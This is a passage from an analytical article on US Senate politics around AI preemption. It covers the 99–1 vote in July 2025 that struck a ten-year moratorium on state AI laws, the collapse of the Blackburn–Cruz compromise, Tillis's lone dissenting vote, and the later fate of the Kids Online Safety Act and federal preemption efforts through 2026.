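For a year the pessimists seemed to be right, since Cruz's committee did not advance KOSA. Then, in May 2026, Cruz promised parents at a rally outside the Capitol that the committee would advance it, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The committee did so by voice vote on August 5, so any resentment Cruz still felt about the previous summer had not stopped the bill. In his prepared remarks, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, he called KOSA "a major effort to protect children online" and noted that it had 75 cosponsors.

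KOSA's larger problem was in the House, which passed its own version on June 29, 2026, exactly a year after the compromise. The vote was 267–117, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). The House version, part of a package called the KIDS Act, left out the duty of care and would require platforms only to have "reasonable policies" to address certain harms. Critics quoted in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) considered that standard too weak.

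The House bill also revived the argument over preemption. Its negotiators had changed the text so that states could pass stricter laws, and Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who helped write the change, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling". But Cantwell said the bill's preemption language would have prevented landmark lawsuits against social media companies in California.

Blackburn told the August committee meeting that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026) reported. House leaders opposed the duty of care just as firmly, which would expose companies to many negligence suits, according to The Record. House Speaker Mike Johnson had raised free speech objections to it in December 2024, about five months before the House passed the moratorium. Blackburn's break with Cruz may have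 delayed KOSA in the Senate, but it did not create the dispute that has held the bill up since.

In June 2026 Blackburn was again trying to trade preemption for KOSA. She was leading work on a package that would block state AI regulation for three years in exchange for KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification rules, according to an Axios report relayed in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). The 2025 deal had offered her, at most, a better chance of Cruz's help later. Under the new package, Congress would have enacted the federal protections together with the preemption. That was consistent with her objection, when she withdrew from the 2025 deal, to blocking state laws before federal ones were in place. Cantwell, her partner in striking the moratorium, opposed the trade and saw no need to tie KOSA to "bad AI policy".

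Blackburn has little time left as a senator to get KOSA passed. She won the election for governor of Tennessee in November 2026 and will leave the Senate in January (Skinner, 2026, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*). The current Congress also ends in January, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. As of early December, the full Senate had apparently not voted on the committee's version of KOSA. Supporters' remaining hope for this Congress was the short session after the election, but Thune would first have to schedule a vote, and then either the House would have to accept a duty of care or the Senate would have to give it up.

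## How did the vote become 99–1, and what did it measure?

The Senate voted on the moratorium early Tuesday, July 1, 2025, about eight hours after Blackburn's office confirmed that she had left the deal. The Daily Caller News Foundation put the vote at shortly after 4 a.m., and EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) put it at around 4:30. The Congressional Record lists the vote under June 30 because the Senate had been in session without a break since Monday morning.

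Blackburn's amendment, number 2814, had a single line: "Strike section 40012." That section contained the moratorium and the $500 million in new BEAD money, so the amendment removed both. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) lists the result as record vote 363, with 99 in favor and one against.

### Ten years or five?

Section 40012 still contained the ten-year pause when the Senate struck the section. The compromise would have replaced it with a five-year version, but Cruz withdrew the compromise just before the vote.

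Several news reports wrongly gave the length of the defeated moratorium as five years. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) described the five-year freeze as the provision's "final form". The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) said the Senate had cut the pause to five years before defeating it, and The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation* reported that a five-year moratorium had failed 99–1. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) and The Washington Times (2025) correctly gave the length as ten years.

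The Senate never voted on the compromise, and nobody knows exactly how many senators would have supported it. The error makes the 99–1 result look like an overwhelming defeat for the compromise.

### Counting the votes before the roll call

Cruz's side could lose three Republicans and still keep the section, because an amendment to strike it would fail on a tie. Two other amendments failed 50–50 that night. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii had tried to strike a tax credit for school scholarships, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland had tried to strike $100 million for the White House budget office.

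While Blackburn still supported the compromise, its firmest Republican opponents were Hawley, Paul and Johnson, and Cruz could lose only three Republicans. Susan Collins of Maine was a fourth opponent. Communications Daily reported that she cosponsored Blackburn's amendment, and the Congressional Record shows that Lisa Murkowski of Alaska did too.

| Senators voting to strike the section | Total |
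|---|---|
| 47 Democrats, Hawley, Paul and Johnson | 50 (amendment fails) |
| The same, plus Collins | 51 (amendment passes) |
| The same, plus Murkowski and Blackburn | 53 |
| The same, plus Cornyn, Cramer and Rick Scott, who had voiced concern | 56 |
| Actual result | 99 |

If Republican leaders had fought for the section, the result would probably have been between 53–47 and 56–44. This estimate assumes every Democrat would have voted to strike and leaves out wavering Republicans such as Lindsey Graham.

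Blackburn's amendment needed only a simple majority. Republicans had stopped several other amendments by objecting that the changes would push spending over a committee's limit, an objection that takes 60 votes to waive. This objection defeated an attempt by Patty Murray of Washington to protect Planned Parenthood's funding. It would not have worked against Blackburn's amendment, because hers saved $500 million.

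Cruz probably overstated the compromise's support when he told the Senate that it "would have passed easily". He needed 50 votes and a tiebreaker from Vice President Vance to put the new text into the bill. If Hawley, Paul and Johnson had joined the Democrats in opposing it, he could not have lost anyone else. Collins and Murkowski must have signed Blackburn's amendment after the deal collapsed, so they might have accepted the compromise. Some of the three firm opponents might have accepted it too. Even so, Cruz could have lost few Republican votes, and a senator could also have raised a new Byrd rule objection to the revised wording.

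### Cruz gives up the section

When Cruz rose to speak, the compromise was still on Thune's list of upcoming amendments, under the name "Blackburn-Cruz". Cruz called it up and defended it. He said he had spoken to Trump the night before and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement".

Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the collapse. He named China, California governor Gavin Newsom, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and "radical leftwing groups", but did not mention the 17 Republican governors or Steve Bannon. He also rebuked Blackburn without naming her: "In this body, your word is your currency." He said the other side had backed out "a couple of hours ago", which suggests the two senators may have kept talking after her office announced her withdrawal.

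Cruz then said that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", so he withdrew the compromise and proposed that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted. Blackburn thanked Cruz for his work, argued for striking the section, and asked for a recorded vote, in which Cruz voted for her amendment.

The 99–1 tally therefore exists only because Blackburn asked for it. If the Senate had followed Cruz's suggestion, the section would still have been removed, but there would have been no tally to cite as evidence.

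### Why the other Republicans followed

By the time the Senate voted, the moratorium's sponsor had abandoned it. A Republican who voted to keep it would have publicly opposed many of his party's governors and attorneys general, with no chance of winning.

More urgently, Republican leaders were still looking for 50 votes for the whole bill at 6 a.m., The Washington Times reported, and they wanted to pass it before the July 4 recess. If it passed, the bill had to return to the House, which had passed its own version by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had said she would have voted against that version if she had known about the moratorium. Blackburn mentioned concerned House members in her floor speech. Republican leaders could have lost votes in both chambers by keeping the moratorium, and they probably lost none by dropping it.

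The White House gave Republicans little reason to vote to keep the moratorium. Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the pause, as did Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). But Trump did not publicly press senators to save it. The only evidence that he liked the compromise is Cruz's account of a private conversation, and by then the compromise was no longer available. Republicans who voted to strike the ten-year text were also helping to pass the bill Trump cared about most.

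Neil Chilson, who had defended the moratorium, said, according to a secondhand account, that this was not a real vote and that Republicans had voted together to save face. He had a reason to play down his own side's defeat, but Cruz's speech largely supports this explanation. Cruz said that colleagues did not want to vote on the question, and he gave up before the voting started.

Republicans had probably decided to stop fighting for the moratorium, and Blackburn's request forced them to do so on the record. The speech fits less well with the idea that they planned the 99–1 result as a show of unity, because Cruz wanted a vote without recorded names. Leaders may have told senators to vote yes, or senators may have seen that the fight was over. Either way, most of the Republican votes are very weak evidence of what those senators thought of preemption.

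### Why did Tillis vote no?

Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator who voted to keep the section. He defended the policy when The Dispatch asked him about it later in July, though TIME carried an anonymous suggestion that his vote, cast at four in the morning, was a mistake. Tillis said that a patchwork of state rules would be "a huge mistake" because China was not regulating AI province by province. He compared regulating state by state to putting "a little bit of water in our gas tank".

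Another theory, that Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle, has only weak support in the Congressional Record. From Hirono's amendment onward, the Senate took recorded votes on adopting 12 amendments besides Blackburn's, and Tillis opposed all 12. But Democrats had offered nine of them, and nearly all Republicans voted no on those. Most Republicans also opposed a tenth, Mike Lee's proposal to end wind and solar tax credits sooner. The other two were Graham's package of final changes and the substitute amendment containing the Senate's full text of the bill. Tillis had good reason to reject both because he opposed the bill itself.

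Two earlier votes count against the theory that Tillis opposed all amendments. John Cornyn wanted to cut Medicaid funding for states that give health coverage to certain immigrants charged with crimes, and John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted a larger tax deduction for teachers' supplies. Democrats raised budget objections to both amendments, and Tillis voted to waive those objections. Both amendments failed when the Senate rejected the waivers, so a senator who opposed all amendments would have voted against waiving.

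The simplest explanation is that Tillis meant what he told The Dispatch. He was also unusually free to act on it, because he had announced on Sunday that he would not run again. He said this gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. He had already broken with his party over the bill, and he voted against it later on Tuesday. He voted to keep the moratorium in a bill he was trying to defeat, so he was probably not doing Cruz or Senate leaders a favor.

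### What the other 99 agreed on

Opponents of the moratorium presented the result as a defense of state regulation. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, wrote, "This is how you take on big tech!" In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell said the Senate had declared that "we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws", but she also welcomed the chance to work on "a new federal framework" for AI.

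The senators who voted yes disagreed about who should regulate AI and how much. Within weeks of voting yes, Cruz told reporters that the moratorium would "absolutely" come back, though "time will tell" in what form. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chaired the Senate's AI caucus with the Democrat Martin Heinrich, wanted a single national policy "that people have agreed to in advance". Heinrich doubted that Republicans had much interest in guardrails. Hawley feared that AI would transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution had, and take the jobs of accountants, lawyers and truck drivers.

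Senators voted only on whether to strike the moratorium, so the result doesn't show which of these views they held. A senator could have voted yes because they supported state laws or because Congress had no federal standard ready. Axios reported that some Republicans objected because the pause put popular broadband grants at risk. Others may have thought a budget bill was the wrong place for the policy, or wanted to move on to the next amendment.

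A near-unanimous vote is also weak evidence of commitment when nobody gains from voting no. Shortly before Cruz spoke, Joni Ernst of Iowa proposed ending unemployment payments to people who earn a million dollars or more. She reminded her colleagues that the Senate had once approved a similar proposal 100–0, but it never became law.

### Preemption after the vote

Supporters of preemption tried again within five months, which suggests that the 99 senators had not all rejected preemption itself. In late 2025 House Republican leaders sought to add it to the annual defense bill, but they dropped the idea in early December after members of both parties objected.

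Trump had not publicly fought for the moratorium in June, but by then he was openly calling for one federal standard. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to deny some leftover BEAD money to states whose laws it considered too burdensome, much as Cruz had tried to do through Congress. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation.

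A House draft in June 2026 would have preempted state AI laws for three years, and a Senate draft followed in September. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither.

Blackburn and Cruz both still supported some form of preemption after they fell out over the compromise. Cruz had never stopped supporting it, and by June 2026 Blackburn was working on a deal to trade preemption for the Kids Online Safety Act. That deal makes it hard to read her amendment as a stand for states' rights.

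The 99–1 tally greatly overstated the opposition to preemption, but the later failures suggest that a majority did oppose the moratorium. Outside budget reconciliation, supporters also need 60 votes, so they would need at least seven Democrats even if all 53 Republicans agreed.
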